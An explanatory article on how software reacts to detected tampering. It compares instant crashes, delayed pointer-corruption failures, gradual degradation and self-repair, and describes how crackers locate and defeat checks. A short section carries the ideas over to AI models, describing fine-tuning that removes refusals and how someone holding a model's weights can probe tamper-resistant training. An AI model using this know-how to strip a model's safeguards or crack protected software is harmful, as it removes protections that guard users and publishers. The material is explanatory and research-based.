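# Immediate, delayed and disguised responses to detected tampering, in software and in AI models

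## What happens after a program detects tampering?

Tamper-resistant software checks whether anyone has changed it and reacts if so. Publishers of games, media players, licence managers and banking apps use it, mostly to stop people from running unpaid copies or bypassing limits on what the program will do. Tamper detection is the code that identifies an unauthorised change. Tamper response is what the program does next, such as stopping at once, crashing an hour later or continuing to run badly. Most of the engineering effort has gone into detection. In *Delayed and Controlled Failures in Tamper-Resistant Software*, Tan, Chen and Jakubowski described the response as neglected and traced many successful attacks on commercial products to it, because attackers look for the weakest point and that was often a crude response.

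### An attacker who owns the machine

Most computer security protects a machine's owner from outsiders, but software protection has to defend a publisher's program on a computer that belongs to the attacker. Researchers call this person a man-at-the-end attacker, in contrast to the man in the middle, who intercepts messages between two parties. Encryption works well against interception, but it can't fully protect a program from the person running it. InformIT's book chapter *What Is Surreptitious Software?* explains that the buyer's computer has to execute the program, so the code and any secret inside it must at some point exist there in readable form, and the buyer can then do anything with them.

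In *Towards a Formal Model for Software Tamper Resistance*, Basile, Di Carlo and colleagues listed what an attacker can do in practice. The attacker can read and write every memory location, processor register and file. They can pause the program before or after any machine instruction, inspect and change the values in use, and then let it continue. They can also record a run and replay it, or run the program inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that repeatedly presents the same surroundings as if no time had passed.

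In *Man-At-The-End*, Collberg (2014) gives a teaching example of a licence check that aborts the program if the date is later than 17 August. An attacker can delete the check, producing a crack (a copy with the protection removed), or leave the program alone and set the computer's clock back. Basile and colleagues describe an attack on programs that inspect their own code, in which the attacker makes the program read the original instructions while the processor executes altered ones.

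Pirates use both routes against current games. Denuvo, which sells anti-tamper software for PC games, sued a cracker known as voices38 in September 2026 for bypassing that software in at least 26 games, according to VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026). Since late 2025 pirates have also had a bypass that installs a driver in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it intercepts Denuvo's security checks and answers them. People still download cracks because some players do not want a hacker's code running at that level, VGC reports. When such a bypass works, the program never detects the tampering, so its choice of response hardly matters.

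Ahmadvand, Pretschner and Kelbert state in *A Taxonomy of Software Integrity Protection Techniques* that attackers with enough time and resources eventually defeat every scheme. According to *Design, Implementation, and Automation of a Risk Management Approach* (2023), the aim of protection is to delay attacks, raise their expected cost and lower their expected return, which deters some attackers altogether. Delay may be enough for a game. InformIT notes that a developer may be happy with a few extra weeks, since most of the revenue comes soon after release.

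The number of weeks a given technique delays an attacker is much harder to establish. *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research* (2023) reports that the field has no universally accepted way of evaluating protection, and Ahmadvand and colleagues knew of no study that had measured resilience thoroughly.

### Detection and response as separate parts

A checksum is a short value that a fixed calculation produces from a much longer block of data, such as part of a program's code. The publisher stores the correct value in advance. If the running program repeats the calculation and gets a different value, the code has changed.

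In *A Survey of Anti-Tamper Technologies*, Bryant, Atallah and Stytz (2004) call code that checks for tampering or otherwise defends the program a guard. They recommend using many guards that protect each other as well as the program, since a single guard gives the attacker a single target. Instead of using checksums, a guard can examine the program's behavior, such as the values its functions return. Ahmadvand and colleagues divide detection into a monitor, which gathers evidence, and a check, which determines whether the evidence amounts to tampering.

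In the simplest design, the program reacts immediately, for example by stopping when a checksum is wrong. Tan and colleagues argue for keeping three locations apart: the detection site, where the program registers the change; the response site, where it does the damage; and the failure site, where the damage shows. In their model, the detection code never calls the response code. It sets a covert flag, a disguised piece of data, which response code elsewhere in the program reads and acts on. In a game, a check in the opening menu could set a flag, the sound code could read it and corrupt a value, and the crash could come when the player next saves.

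What the response does is a separate choice. Bryant and colleagues describe a range from mild reactions through crashes to subtle errors in the program's answers, and say the choice depends on the publisher's business model and the adversary it expects. The program can also hide its response from the attacker by reporting the tampering to the publisher and otherwise behaving normally.

Viticchié, Basile and colleagues, in *Reactive Attestation*, are sceptical of tamper responses that run on the attacker's machine. They write that code that halts a program will "stand out like a lighthouse". Responses that degrade the service are harder to find, but they depend so closely on what each program does that a general-purpose tool cannot easily add them. The paper's solution moves part of the program to the publisher's server, which stops serving any copy that fails its checks. The attacker cannot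 disable this response because they do not control the server. The drawbacks are that the program must need the server for something the attacker cannot easily imitate, and that a program that used to work offline no longer does.

It may seem odd that ruining one's own product counts as a defence at all. Basile and colleagues give a formal reason. Suppose the defender has goals D₁, …, Dₙ, each of which a given run of the program either meets or fails. An attack succeeds when

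(¬D₁ ∨ … ∨ ¬Dₙ) ∧ (D₁ ∨ … ∨ Dₙ)

or in words, when at least one goal fails and at least one still holds. A run in which every goal fails does not count, because a program altered beyond recognition is worth no more to the attacker than one they never started. A game's publisher wants the game to play properly and wants only buyers to play it. The cracker wants a copy that plays properly for everyone. A response that spoils the play takes away the part the cracker was trying to keep.

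### How a cracker works

Researchers rarely get to watch crackers work. *How Professional Hackers Understand Protected Code while Performing Attack Tasks* (Ceccato, Tonella and colleagues, 2017) uses a close substitute, the written reports of professional testers whom three security companies had asked to break the companies' own protected products. The products were a media player, a licence manager and a system for one-time passwords. Seven researchers annotated the reports independently, making 459 annotations in all, and then worked out together what the testers had been doing.

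The testers first set up an environment where they could control how the program ran. They studied the code, focused on a manageable part of it, and guessed how the protection worked. Then they changed something, ran the program, looked at the result and decided what to do next. Throughout, they estimated how much work each approach would take and dropped the laborious ones, even those that might have been very effective.

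Failures helped the testers find protections. One tester could not attach a debugger (a tool for pausing a program and inspecting it) because another process was already attached in its place, and concluded that this was a deliberate defence. Ceccato and colleagues found that an unexpected crash could also point to a protection the testers had not known about, but it could instead mean that a tool had reached its limits.

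The study rests on three reports, none of which recorded how long each activity took. It is good evidence for the cycle of changing, running and watching, but it doesn't show how much a slower cycle would hinder attackers. Tan and colleagues argue that if a tampered program fails only after a day, the attacker loses a day on every wrong attempt. Someone with twenty ideas to test would need up to twenty days instead of an afternoon. But the same attacker could test all twenty at once on separate virtual machines, so the full delay applies only when each idea depends on the result of the last one.

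### Four ways in which responses differ

Tan and colleagues set out principles for a good response, and these give most of what one needs to compare one response with another.

- **How soon it comes.** The measure is the time, or the number of instructions the computer executes, between the response and the failure.
- **How far from the check it shows.** Tan and colleagues measure distance inside a program by counting the function calls between response and failure.
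- **How certainly it comes.** A tampered program should fail eventually with high probability, and preferably not in the middle of a sensitive operation.
- **How visibly it comes.** This is a matter of what the person at the screen can see: whether anything is wrong, and whether it looks like a punishment.

Visibility differs slightly from stealth, the property in the original. Tan and colleagues use "stealth" to mean that the response code should resemble the surrounding code, so that a scanning tool does not pick it out. But such code can still cause a very conspicuous crash.

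| Response | How soon | How far from the check | How certainly | How visibly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant crash | At once | Same place | Every time | Obvious |
| Delayed crash | Seconds to days later | Another part of the program | Almost always, in the end | Obvious when it comes, but may pass for a bug |
| Random fault | Differs from run to run | Can differ from run to run | Only on some runs | Noticeable, easy to take for a bug |
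| Spoiled game | Gradually, or late in play | Spread through the game | High for anyone who plays long enough | Low at first; looks like bad luck or poor play |

An instant crash is at one end of every scale. In the textbook version, the program divides by zero as soon as the check fails. A delayed crash happens later and farther from the check, but it is still certain. Random faults are less certain, so a few users of a cracked copy may never meet one. In a spoiled game, the program keeps running but the play gets worse. Tan and colleagues mention a game in which the player's movements and aim become increasingly erratic, and the makers of *Spyro: Year of the Dragon* also hid punishments in their game.

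Any detection code can produce a false positive and respond to tampering in an unmodified copy. Delayed and disguised responses make this error harder for innocent users to recognize than an instant crash does. If a game stops with a clear message, the buyer can at least complain about the right problem, but if their aim starts to drift instead, they will probably conclude that the game is bad.

### What the attacker learns from a failure

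A failure can give an attacker two kinds of information. A localization signal is anything in the failure that reveals where the check or the defence is. A success signal is anything that shows the attacker whether an attempt to remove the protection has worked.

Suppose a flat has four smoke alarms and one starts to chirp because its battery is low. The tenant can hear that the chirp comes from the hall, which is a localization signal. The tenant changes the battery there and the chirping stops, which is a success signal. If the flat echoes so badly that the tenant cannot tell which alarm is chirping, they can still change one battery at a time and listen after each, which takes four batteries at most. If the alarm chirps only once an hour, the same method works but takes most of a morning. An alarm that went dead without a sound would defeat the tenant, because silence could then mean either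 that everything was fine or that the alarm had stopped working.

An instant crash shows an attacker both where the check is and that the attempt to defeat it failed. A delayed crash hides the location fairly well, but an attacker who waits long enough still finds out that the attempt failed. If the faults are random, one clean run is little evidence of success. A game that is spoiled only in later levels can mislead the attacker, who sees it start and play normally and may release a copy that still contains a working defence.

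A measure of protection strength can easily omit the success signal. In a doctoral dissertation, Ahmadvand rates protections by localizability, the probability that an attacker finds them, and defeatability, the estimated number of steps needed to disable them. A localization signal makes a protection easier to find, while a success signal lets the attacker know when to stop. Sometimes the success signal is enough for the attacker, even without a localization signal.

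### Weights and fine-tuning

The same questions arise for AI models, though the terms differ. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, typically billions of numbers set during training. At each step of training, a program computes the loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones, and the gradient, which gives for each weight how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a much smaller set of examples, and people can use it to make a model stop refusing harmful requests. Some researchers therefore train models to collapse, or lose their general abilities, when anyone tries this. Someone who holds a model's weights, meaning the file that contains these numbers, can copy the model, change it,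 measure the loss after every step, and go back to the saved original whenever an attempt goes wrong.

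## Why does an immediate crash show an attacker where the check is?

The simplest tamper response fits on one line:

`if tampered_with() then i=1/0`

Tan and colleagues use this line as their example of a naive response, and they note that Collberg and Thomborson had used it before them in *Watermarking, Tamper-Proofing, and Obfuscation* (2002). `tampered_with()` stands for any detection code that returns yes or no, such as a checksum comparison. If it returns yes, the program tries to divide one by zero. The processor cannot carry out that instruction, so it raises an error and the operating system ends the program. The division is there only to cause the crash, and nothing else in the program needs its result.

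### From the crash back to the check

An attacker can run the modified program under a debugger, which halts at the instruction that caused the error and shows where it is. The instructions just before the division call the check and skip the division if it finds no tampering, so the attacker can find the check by reading a few lines up. They can then change the program so that it always skips the division. The checksum still runs and still comes out wrong, but it no longer causes a crash.

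Moving the division into its own function doesn't help much to hide the check. While a program runs, the computer keeps a list, known as the call stack, of the functions that have started but not finished, and a debugger can display it. Suppose the main program calls a function that loads a saved game, which calls a function that checks the files, which calls a function that divides by zero. When the program crashes, all four are on the stack in order, so the attacker can follow them back to the check. In *Tamper Response Mechanism* (2007), Microsoft's patent application for the system that Tan and colleagues built, the function that contains the detection code therefore leaves the stack before the program fails.

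An attacker finds and removes a check by ordinary debugging. In *Run-Time Randomization to Mitigate Tampering*, Anckaert, Jakubowski and colleagues (2007) describe a cycle in which the cracker locates the origin of the unwanted behaviour, alters it, and tests the result. Their example is a player who wants a game character to stop losing health. Changing the number on the screen doesn't help, because it only displays a value stored elsewhere. The player has to find the code that lowers that value. Programmers also have to trace bugs back to their origin, and they often struggle even to reproduce them. An immediate crash is one of the easiest bugs to fix because it happens on every run, in the same place, moments after its cause.

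The attacker can also find the check without running the program. Programmers almost never divide by a constant zero on purpose, so a search of the code for that operation will return a short list, mostly of tamper responses. This is worse for the defender than a crash trace, which exposes only one check. If a publisher has put the same line in fifty places, one search can find all fifty, including those that have never been triggered on the attacker's machine.

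A designer could disguise the zero, for example by calculating it from other values while the program runs. The search would then fail, but the debugger would still halt at the division. The calling program Skype tried to hide where its crash came from. *Silver Needle in the Skype* (Biondi and Desclaux, 2006) reports that when Skype detected a debugger, it filled the processor's registers with random values and jumped to a random page of memory. This destroyed the call stack, along with the record of where the program had been.

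Biondi and Desclaux found the check even though the crash itself didn't lead them to it, because Skype had to set aside that page of memory in advance and used unusual settings to do so. They watched for a request with those settings, found where the program stored the page's location, and set the debugger to halt when anything used that location. This led them to the detection code.

Skype's nearly 300 checksum routines had a similar weakness. Each was written a little differently and run at random, with dummy instructions mixed in, but they all set a starting position, looped through a stretch of code, and tested or used the total. The pattern was ordinary, but its repetition let Biondi and Desclaux write a script that recognised it. They replaced each loop with the correct total, so the checks always passed and Skype ran faster.

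### A check with only two answers

An attacker who controls the machine can bypass even a strong check, such as a longer checksum or a digital signature that nobody can forge. Collins (1994), an Apple employee, argued in *Tamper-Proof Software?*, a message to the Cypherpunks mailing list, that any such mechanism comes down to a question (is this the original software?), a yes or no answer, and an action, which is to continue or quit. The attacker doesn't have to produce a convincing yes, because it is "sufficient to avoid the test or refuse to quit".

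An attacker can reverse the decision that depends on a signature by changing one instruction, even though forging a good signature might take longer than the age of the universe. The strength of the cryptography matters only if the program also needs its result for something else. Collins pointed out that even if the program uses a correct checksum as the key to decrypt part of itself, the attacker can save the key from an unmodified run or keep the decrypted part.

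*A Graph Game Model for Software Tamper Protection* (Dedić, Jakubowski and Venkatesan, 2007) ranks common protection schemes by security and puts the single licence check at the bottom. In that scheme, the program calls one routine from many places and continues only if the routine returns "true". An attacker maps which parts of the program call which, picks out the routine, and rewrites it to always return "true". Scattering varied copies of the check through the program improves security, but less than one might hope, because an attacker who finds one copy can use matching tools to search for similar code.

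According to Tan and colleagues, some products that relied on a CD or a dongle (a small device that plugs into the computer) made only one or a few checks for it. They blame this partly on developers who bought a protection system and used only its simplest or default features. An attacker needs to disable only the detection or the response, so it made sense to start with the neglected response. This plausibly explains why attackers often broke commercial protections at the response first, but Tan and colleagues cite only a practitioner's handbook for that pattern and give no count of broken products.

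Tan and colleagues credit Collberg and Thomborson with a brief earlier discussion of the remedy, which is to separate the failure from its cause in both space and time. They say that programmers of copy protection had long passed the idea around as informal advice. The abstract of a 2000 technical report with the same title as Collberg and Thomborson's article describes tamper-proofing as a way to ensure that unauthorised changes result in code that doesn't work. The divide-by-zero line does that, but the attacker will study the failure and try again, which is why the failure should be separated from the check.

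### The attacker learns that the attempt failed

If the program crashes within a second of starting, the attacker also learns that they haven't succeeded yet and can go straight on to another idea.

If the attacker knows that every check responds at once, a run without a crash is also evidence that no working check remains in the parts of the program that ran. Other parts may still contain one, because an immediate response follows detection, which can come long after the tampering. A check that first runs in a game's last level can crash the game instantly, ten hours after the player started. Anckaert and colleagues point out that testing can reveal unwanted behaviour but cannot prove that none is left. A publisher can exploit this by placing an instant response in rarely used code, but pirates then get everything that comes before it.

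Suppose a designer makes the program crash immediately without leaving any trace of where the check was. An attacker has made 32 independent changes, and one of them sets off a check. They undo 16 of the changes and run the program again. If it still crashes, the change responsible is among the 16 that remain. Otherwise, it is among the 16 they undid. Each further run halves the number of candidates, so five runs are enough to find it. For *n* changes, this takes about log₂ *n* runs, or about ten for a thousand changes.

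This search finds the change that the check detected, but not the check itself. However, the attacker now knows which stretch of code is guarded, and a checksum has to read that code as data. Programs seldom read their own code as data, and Dedić and colleagues point out that an attacker can set a trap for such reads. A reliable signal of whether tampering succeeded can therefore be enough to locate the hidden check.

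Dedić and colleagues describe another attack that relies only on crashes. The attacker saves the program's complete state just before a suspicious decision and runs it down several paths from there. If most of them crash at the same place, the cause must lie before the saved point, so the attacker moves further back and tries again. They therefore want a program to reveal nothing in response to a small, local change. A crash soon after someone alters a single register, they write, provides "vital clues" to bypassing the protection.

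Their proposal is to withhold the response until several checks have failed. The program contains *k* checks and responds only when at least *f* of them fail. Each check in turn covers *s* fragments of code, and fails only if all *s* have changed. One way to arrange this is to calculate a hash (a kind of checksum) *h* for each fragment, subtract the correct value *h\**, and multiply the differences:

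(h₁ − h₁\*) × (h₂ − h₂\*) × … × (hₛ − hₛ\*)

The check fails only when the product of the differences is not zero. If even one fragment is intact, its difference is zero, so the product is zero and the check passes.

This spoils the simple halving search. If the crash needs two changes and they fall in different halves, each half runs without crashing on its own, and the attacker has to try combinations. The drawback is that the program does not respond to small changes, including a small change that gives the attacker everything they want. Dedić and colleagues deal with this by copying the licence check into many parts of the program, so that a working crack has to alter many fragments. Their estimates of how long an attack would take depend on conjectures about how uniform a tool can make the code look, and Skype's checksum routines illustrate how hard it is to make code look uniform.

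### When stopping at once is the better choice

For some programs, even a few minutes of use after tampering is a loss. A media player that keeps running for an hour may decrypt most of a film, and a banking app may need only a minute to complete a fraudulent payment. Stopping immediately prevents both. The case for an immediate stop is weaker for a game, since ten minutes of play is worth little to a pirate and the publisher may even welcome the advertising. The benefit also lasts only until an attacker removes the check, after which they have the whole program and no further trouble from that check.

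A better argument for stopping immediately is that it makes testing easier, which matters for nearly every product. A developer who tampers with a copy on purpose expects a single result and sees it straight away. Accidental triggers are also easier to notice. PreEmptive's *Tamper Check and Response*, the documentation for a commercial protection tool, warns that an Android library containing tamper checks will respond as if it had been tampered with when it is built into an app, unless the app has the signing certificate that the check expects. If the response is an immediate exit, the developer will probably discover the problem on the first run. But an example in the documentation sets the probability of an exit at 5%. If that applies each time the function runs, a tester who runs it ten times has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of seeing nothing wrong and shipping the app.

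An immediate stop can also protect an honest user's data. Tan and colleagues list file corruption among the ways a program might degrade after tampering. If a user's copy does this by mistake, the user may save damaged work for weeks and overwrite the good backups, which is much worse than losing the program for an afternoon. But to protect data reliably, the program should close its files and explain why it is stopping, and a crash from dividing by zero does neither. The lecture slides *What is tamperproofing?* warn about a program that crashes with a file open. *Tamper-Tolerant Software* (Jakubowski, Saw and Venkatesan, 2009) reports that both crashes and gradual failures have caused trouble for developers and users when a bug triggered them, and proposes that the program repair the change instead. An orderly stop gives up some secrecy, because an attacker can also search for the error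 message. It is still the better choice where honest users have valuable data in the program and false positives are a realistic worry, but it may not be in a game where users can lose only a saved position.

The case for an immediate response is strongest for a device built to keep a secret. A hardware security module, a sealed unit that stores cryptographic keys, can erase its keys when a sensor detects that someone has opened the case. Delay would be a mistake, since the attacker could read the keys in the meantime. The attacker learns at once that the attempt failed, and perhaps which sensor detected it, but this matters little because the keys are gone and the next attempt needs another device with the same secret in it.

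Erasure also works only if the attacker can't block it. Early pay-TV smartcards arrived with every channel enabled, and the broadcaster sent signals to switch off the ones a subscriber hadn't paid for. The cards needed a higher voltage to rewrite their memory and received it through a separate contact, so subscribers covered the contact with tape and kept all the channels. Irreversible responses can also harm owners who have done nothing wrong. Bryant and colleagues give the example of a power surge that destroys a trusted processor and, with it, the only key to the owner's hard drive.

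Software alone can't offer this kind of protection on a machine the attacker controls. If a tampered program erases a key from its own files, the attacker restores the files from a copy and starts again, knowing a little more.

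## How can a program be made to fail later and in another place?

Ordinary bugs sometimes produce the kind of failure that a designer of tamper responses wants. Tan and colleagues recall an early system called HUW, which ran normally for about an hour and then crashed. A mistake in its text-handling code had overwritten part of a shared area of memory, but the program did not use that part until an hour later. By then the faulty code had long since finished, and nothing about the crash showed where the damage had come from.

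In 2006 they described a tool that automatically plants bugs like this one in C programs and triggers them only if the program has detected tampering. Designers of copy protection had been separating checks from failures by hand for each product, and rarely explained how.

The failure should occur many function calls after the damage (spatial separation) and a long time after it (temporal separation). The response should also be stealthy, and a tampered copy should eventually fail (predictability). Tan and colleagues suggest measuring stealth by comparing how often each kind of machine instruction occurs in the response code and in the rest of the program.

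### Damaging the program's own data

When a tool damages data at random, the result is unpredictable. If a number normally lies between 3 and 10 and the tool sets it to 100, the program might crash, display something odd, or carry on as before. Damaging a pointer has a more dependable effect. A pointer is a variable that holds the memory address of something else, and a program that dereferences it goes to that address. If the tool sets the pointer to NULL, a value that stands for no address, the program runs unharmed until it dereferences the pointer, and then it crashes.

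Damaging a local pointer delays the crash by almost nothing, because the function it belongs to will probably use it within moments. A global pointer is accessible to the whole program, so one part can set it to NULL and the program will crash only when another part next uses it.

Many programs have few global pointers, so the tool makes more. Suppose a game keeps the player's remaining lives in a global variable. The tool adds a pointer to that variable and rewrites the code to go through the pointer:

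```
int lives;
int *p_lives = &lives;      // added by the tool

lives = lives - 1;          // before
*p_lives = *p_lives - 1;    // after
```

The two versions do the same thing as long as `p_lives` holds the right address. The tamper response is then a single line, `p_lives = NULL;`, which looks like ordinary C. The designer can also choose where the program may crash, because the tool need not rewrite every use. If the code that writes saved games still uses `lives` directly, it will never crash on this pointer and ruin a file. Each rewritten use is somewhat slower because it needs an extra memory access. *Tamper Response Mechanism* includes a version that repeats the step by adding a pointer to the pointer.

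The damaging line runs only if a covert flag shows that a check elsewhere has failed. An attacker could find a plain variable that is 0 in a clean copy and 1 in a tampered one by comparing the memory of the two, so Tan and colleagues advise hiding the flag in a complicated data structure. For example, the detection code might join two lists that otherwise stay separate, and the response code might test whether an item from one list is in the other.

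To keep their description simple, though, they treat detection and response as happening at the same site. Only the crash is then far away, so anyone who finds the line that does the damage will find the check next to it.

### Choosing where to put the damage

The tool now has to pick a function in which to set the pointer to NULL. Tan and colleagues illustrate the choice with a program of five functions, which could be those of a simple chess game:

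```
main
├── play_move        (uses the pointer)
│   ├── check_rules
│   └── draw_board
└── save_game
```

Here `main` calls `play_move`, which calls `check_rules` and `draw_board` and then uses the pointer. Next, `main` calls `save_game`. Suppose `main` then waits for the player's next move and starts again. The tool proceeds as follows.

1. It starts with all five functions as candidates.
2. It finds every function that uses the pointer. In this program that is only `play_move`, so any crash will happen there.
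3. It strikes out `play_move` and every function above it in the diagram, which means `main`. While `play_move` runs, `main` is still on the call stack, and a debugger would list it at the crash.
4. It strikes out functions that run too soon before the pointer's next use. To measure this, the publisher runs the program for a while and records when each function starts and ends. Suppose the average gap is 1 millisecond for `draw_board`, 30 milliseconds for `check_rules` and 4 seconds for `save_game`, because the player stops to think between moves. If the threshold is one second, only `save_game` survives.
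5. It picks at random among the sites that remain and adds the damaging line there.

In a real program several functions may use the same pointer, and a site must then be far from all of them.

The recording in step 4 is the weakest part. Tan and colleagues knew of no way to estimate the time between two function calls by reading the code, so they measured it, but one person's session may not resemble another's. A player who answers every move instantly would cut the delay after `save_game` to almost nothing. A site can also be too far away. If this program quit after saving, the pointer would be damaged after its last use and the program would never crash. It is therefore hard to get both a long delay and a certain failure.

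### The test on Winboard

Tan and colleagues tried the system on Winboard, a chess program with 27,000 lines of C and 297 global variables, any of which could serve as a target. They inserted code to corrupt a chosen pointer in each of 800 functions, then recorded how long the program ran and how many function calls it made before it crashed. The results varied by several orders of magnitude between functions, and the selection method mostly picked functions from the upper end of that range.

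The program crashed around 10,000 function calls after the damage, but only seconds later. That is far sooner than in the example from the same paper's argument for delay, where a program fails after a day.

Part of the shortfall arose because the tests ran automatically, which left out functions that run only when somebody clicks a particular button. Tan and colleagues suggest planting the damage in a function that users call about once an hour. They also suggest adding a random amount to the pointer instead of setting it to NULL, so that several corruptions have to build up before the program crashes. *Tamper Response Mechanism* describes a possible delay of a few minutes to several hours or longer as a feature of the design, but does not report it as a result. It also recommends choosing a pointer that the program uses often, because an attacker will find it harder to tell which one is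 corrupt. However, this would shorten the delay, because the program would use the corrupt pointer sooner and crash.

Tan and colleagues' tool picks variables and sites at random when the publisher builds the program. After that, a tampered copy that takes the same path through its code will crash at the same place every time, so an attacker can study the crash as often as they like. The abstract describes the failures as probabilistic, but checks and responses that vary at random appear only among the proposed extensions.

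No human attacker tried to break the protected Winboard. The paper instead argues that breaking it would be hard because the attacker has to debug a pointer fault without the source, and programmers find such faults hard to debug even in their own code. This is plausible, but the paper also describes a way around the protection. The attacker can follow the pointers while the program runs, find the instruction that gives one of them a nonsensical value, and delete that instruction.

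A debugger that can run a program backwards would make the cause of a delayed crash much easier to find. Jakubowski and colleagues mention such debuggers as a source of useful techniques for defenders, but an attacker could also use one to start at the crash, see which pointer was NULL, and run back to the instruction that last changed it. Ten thousand function calls between that instruction and the crash would be little obstacle, since the debugger does the searching.

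Tan and colleagues propose planting many corruptions, so that the program still fails after the attacker removes one. They also propose moving global data around during the run and briefly giving healthy pointers bad values, which makes the harmful values harder to spot. They were also experimenting with damaging the data that a pointer leads to, such as by breaking the order of a list that the program expects to be sorted. The pointer itself would stay valid, so an attacker watching for nonsensical pointers would find nothing.

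### What a delay costs the attacker

Tan and colleagues compare the delay to the pause that a login system imposes between two password attempts. If an attacker makes *n* attempts one after another, and each wrong one fails only after a delay *d*, the waiting comes to *n* × *d*. With *m* machines working at once it is ⌈*n*/*m*⌉ × *d*, where the brackets mean rounding up. For twenty attempts:

| Delay before the failure | One machine | Five machines | Twenty machines |
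|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 3 min 20 s | 40 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 1 minute | 20 minutes | 4 minutes | 1 minute |
| 1 day | 20 days | 4 days | 1 day |

A delay of seconds, as in Winboard, is a minor annoyance even on one machine. The password comparison no longer holds once the attacker has several machines, because a login system's operator can slow down every attempt on an account, but a game's publisher can't stop anyone from running twenty copies at home.

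More machines don't help when each test depends on the result of the last, but an attacker can often reorganise the work so that the tests can run at the same time. The halving search for one offending change among 32 takes five runs in sequence, and so five delays. With 32 machines, each running a copy with just one of the changes, the attacker waits only once.

The attacker may also be able to shorten the delay. If it depends on the clock, they can set the clock forward. If it depends on a function that users call once an hour, a script can call that function every second. A delay that consists of computation the program has to do is harder to avoid. Even then, the attacker can save the machine's state shortly before the crash and return to it, so they wait only once per attempt, however many times they examine the failure.

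Jakubowski and colleagues adapt a model by Dedić and colleagues into a rough formula for how delay slows an attacker. If a program contains *n* hidden checks, each of which runs with probability *p*, and the attacker needs an average time *d* to tell whether one place contains a check, finding them all takes about *dn*/*p*. Delay raises *d*, which the formula multiplies by *n*/*p*. With 20 checks that always run and a day for each, the search takes about 20 days. The formula assumes that the checks all look different, so that finding one doesn't help to find the next, and it doesn't account for an attacker who uses several machines in parallel.

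### Slow decay, and languages without pointers

Graceful degradation makes a program work worse instead of crashing it. Tan and colleagues list slower running, heavier use of memory or other resources, distorted graphics and corrupted files as possible effects. A tool can add some of these to any program, for example by changing a loop so that its exit condition takes a little longer to satisfy each time the loop runs. If the loop normally takes a hundredth of a second and gains another hundredth each time it runs, the user will notice nothing at first, but by the hundredth run the program will hang for a second. No single response has to stop the program, because the effects add up for as long as the checks keep failing.

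Without a crash, the debugger has no instruction to halt at. Tan and colleagues therefore expect gradual decay to be stealthier and harder to analyse than a definite failure, though they say it is also less predictable. But programmers already find slow loops with profilers, which measure how long each part of a program takes, and an attacker could use one to compare a clean copy with a tampered one. Damage that fits the particular program, such as making the player's aim drift in a game, doesn't show up in that comparison, but somebody has to design and build it by hand.

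Languages such as Java and C# restrict or hide pointers, so the method doesn't carry over directly. Tan and colleagues suggest two substitutes. One part of the program can set an array index beyond the end of the array, so that another part fails when it uses the index. Or it can change a variable that a loop tests before stopping, so that the loop runs for a very long time or forever. Both substitutes need data that distant parts of the program share, but good practice in these languages is to keep data inside the object that uses it. Some shared data exists anyway, in what C# calls public static members, and the tool can create more by turning a fixed value, such as the number of times a loop repeats, into a shared variable. If a good site has no suitable code, the tool can add a loop that does nothing unless the program has detected tampering. Tan and colleagues report no tests of these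 variants.

### Repairing the program instead

A fault that looks like an ordinary bug to an attacker also looks like one to the publisher's own staff. Jakubowski and colleagues, one of whom had worked on the 2006 system, wrote in 2009 that some bugs showed up only in the protected version of a program. Developers then had to debug through their own protection, or through another company's. Honest users who met random failures struggled to file useful bug reports or get support. The researchers give no figures, but the problem follows from the design. If a check fails by mistake in the chess game above, the crash report will name `play_move`, and the developer will start looking in the wrong function.

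Jakubowski and colleagues propose tamper-tolerant software, which undoes the tampering and carries on. The program holds several copies of a block of code, each written differently but giving the same result. It can run them all and take the most common answer. It can also run one copy, check it, and, if the check fails, switch to another copy or overwrite the altered code with a stored version. Or it can pick a copy at random each time. Random choice alone is not enough, because if an attacker has altered one of three copies, the program's chance of avoiding that copy ten times in a row is (2/3)¹⁰, or less than 2%. They suggest combining random choice with rollback, in which the program returns to a saved earlier state and tries again.

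This makes a false positive mostly harmless. If the check wrongly detects tampering, the program replaces good code with equally good code, and the user notices at most a short pause. A cracker who has disabled a licence check sees the change work for a while before the licence check returns.

However, repair does not hide much from the attacker. Jakubowski and colleagues analyse "delayed fixes" almost exactly as they do delayed crashes, because the time normal behaviour takes to return also helps the attacker work out whether the altered code contained a check.

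Repair also makes programs slower and larger. Jakubowski and colleagues built the random-choice version and tested it on five standard programs. With two copies of a quarter of the blocks, the programs took 2.0 to 2.8 times as long to run and were 1.2 to 1.9 times as large. With sixteen copies of every block, they took 10 to 26 times as long, and the largest grew to 27 times its original size. A finished product should do better, because a publisher would duplicate only the sensitive parts, and the compiler had not optimised the code that chose between copies. The rollback test used simulated tampering and could not restore global data, so it worked only for functions that do not change such data. The other two versions were still plans. A game has to draw dozens of frames a second, so even doubling the running time would be too much in or near its main loop, though it might be acceptable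 in a licence check that runs once.

### AI agents and the labour of debugging

Hidden faults protect a program largely because finding them is slow and dull. Tan and colleagues count on this, writing that a day's wait after every failed attempt would frustrate the attacker psychologically. By late 2026, AI agents were doing much of the tedious work that used to wear people out.

The clearest case is decompilation, turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, reported in October that decomp.dev, a site for hobbyists who decompile games, was closing because people using AI had overrun the community. Its administrator, Encounter, wrote that a game of moderate size used to take several active contributors years, and that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra had made the work much faster when people guided them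 and reviewed the code. According to Kicevski (2026), in *decomp.dev Disables Its Public Index as AI-Assisted Ports Strain the Community*, the site removed its public index and stopped taking new entries but kept tracking existing projects.

One developer used 17 AI agents to rebuild a playable 2009 Call of Duty from the compiled game, according to TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids*. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* reports that the work took more than 500 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and that 83% of the functions matched the original byte for byte.

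This weakens the argument for hidden tamper responses that relies on the attacker having no source code. Someone with readable code can search it for every line that might give a pointer a bad value, and an agent can check hundreds of such lines, which a person would find tedious. Tan and colleagues warned that if the planted bugs followed a regular pattern, an attacker could search for it without running the program.

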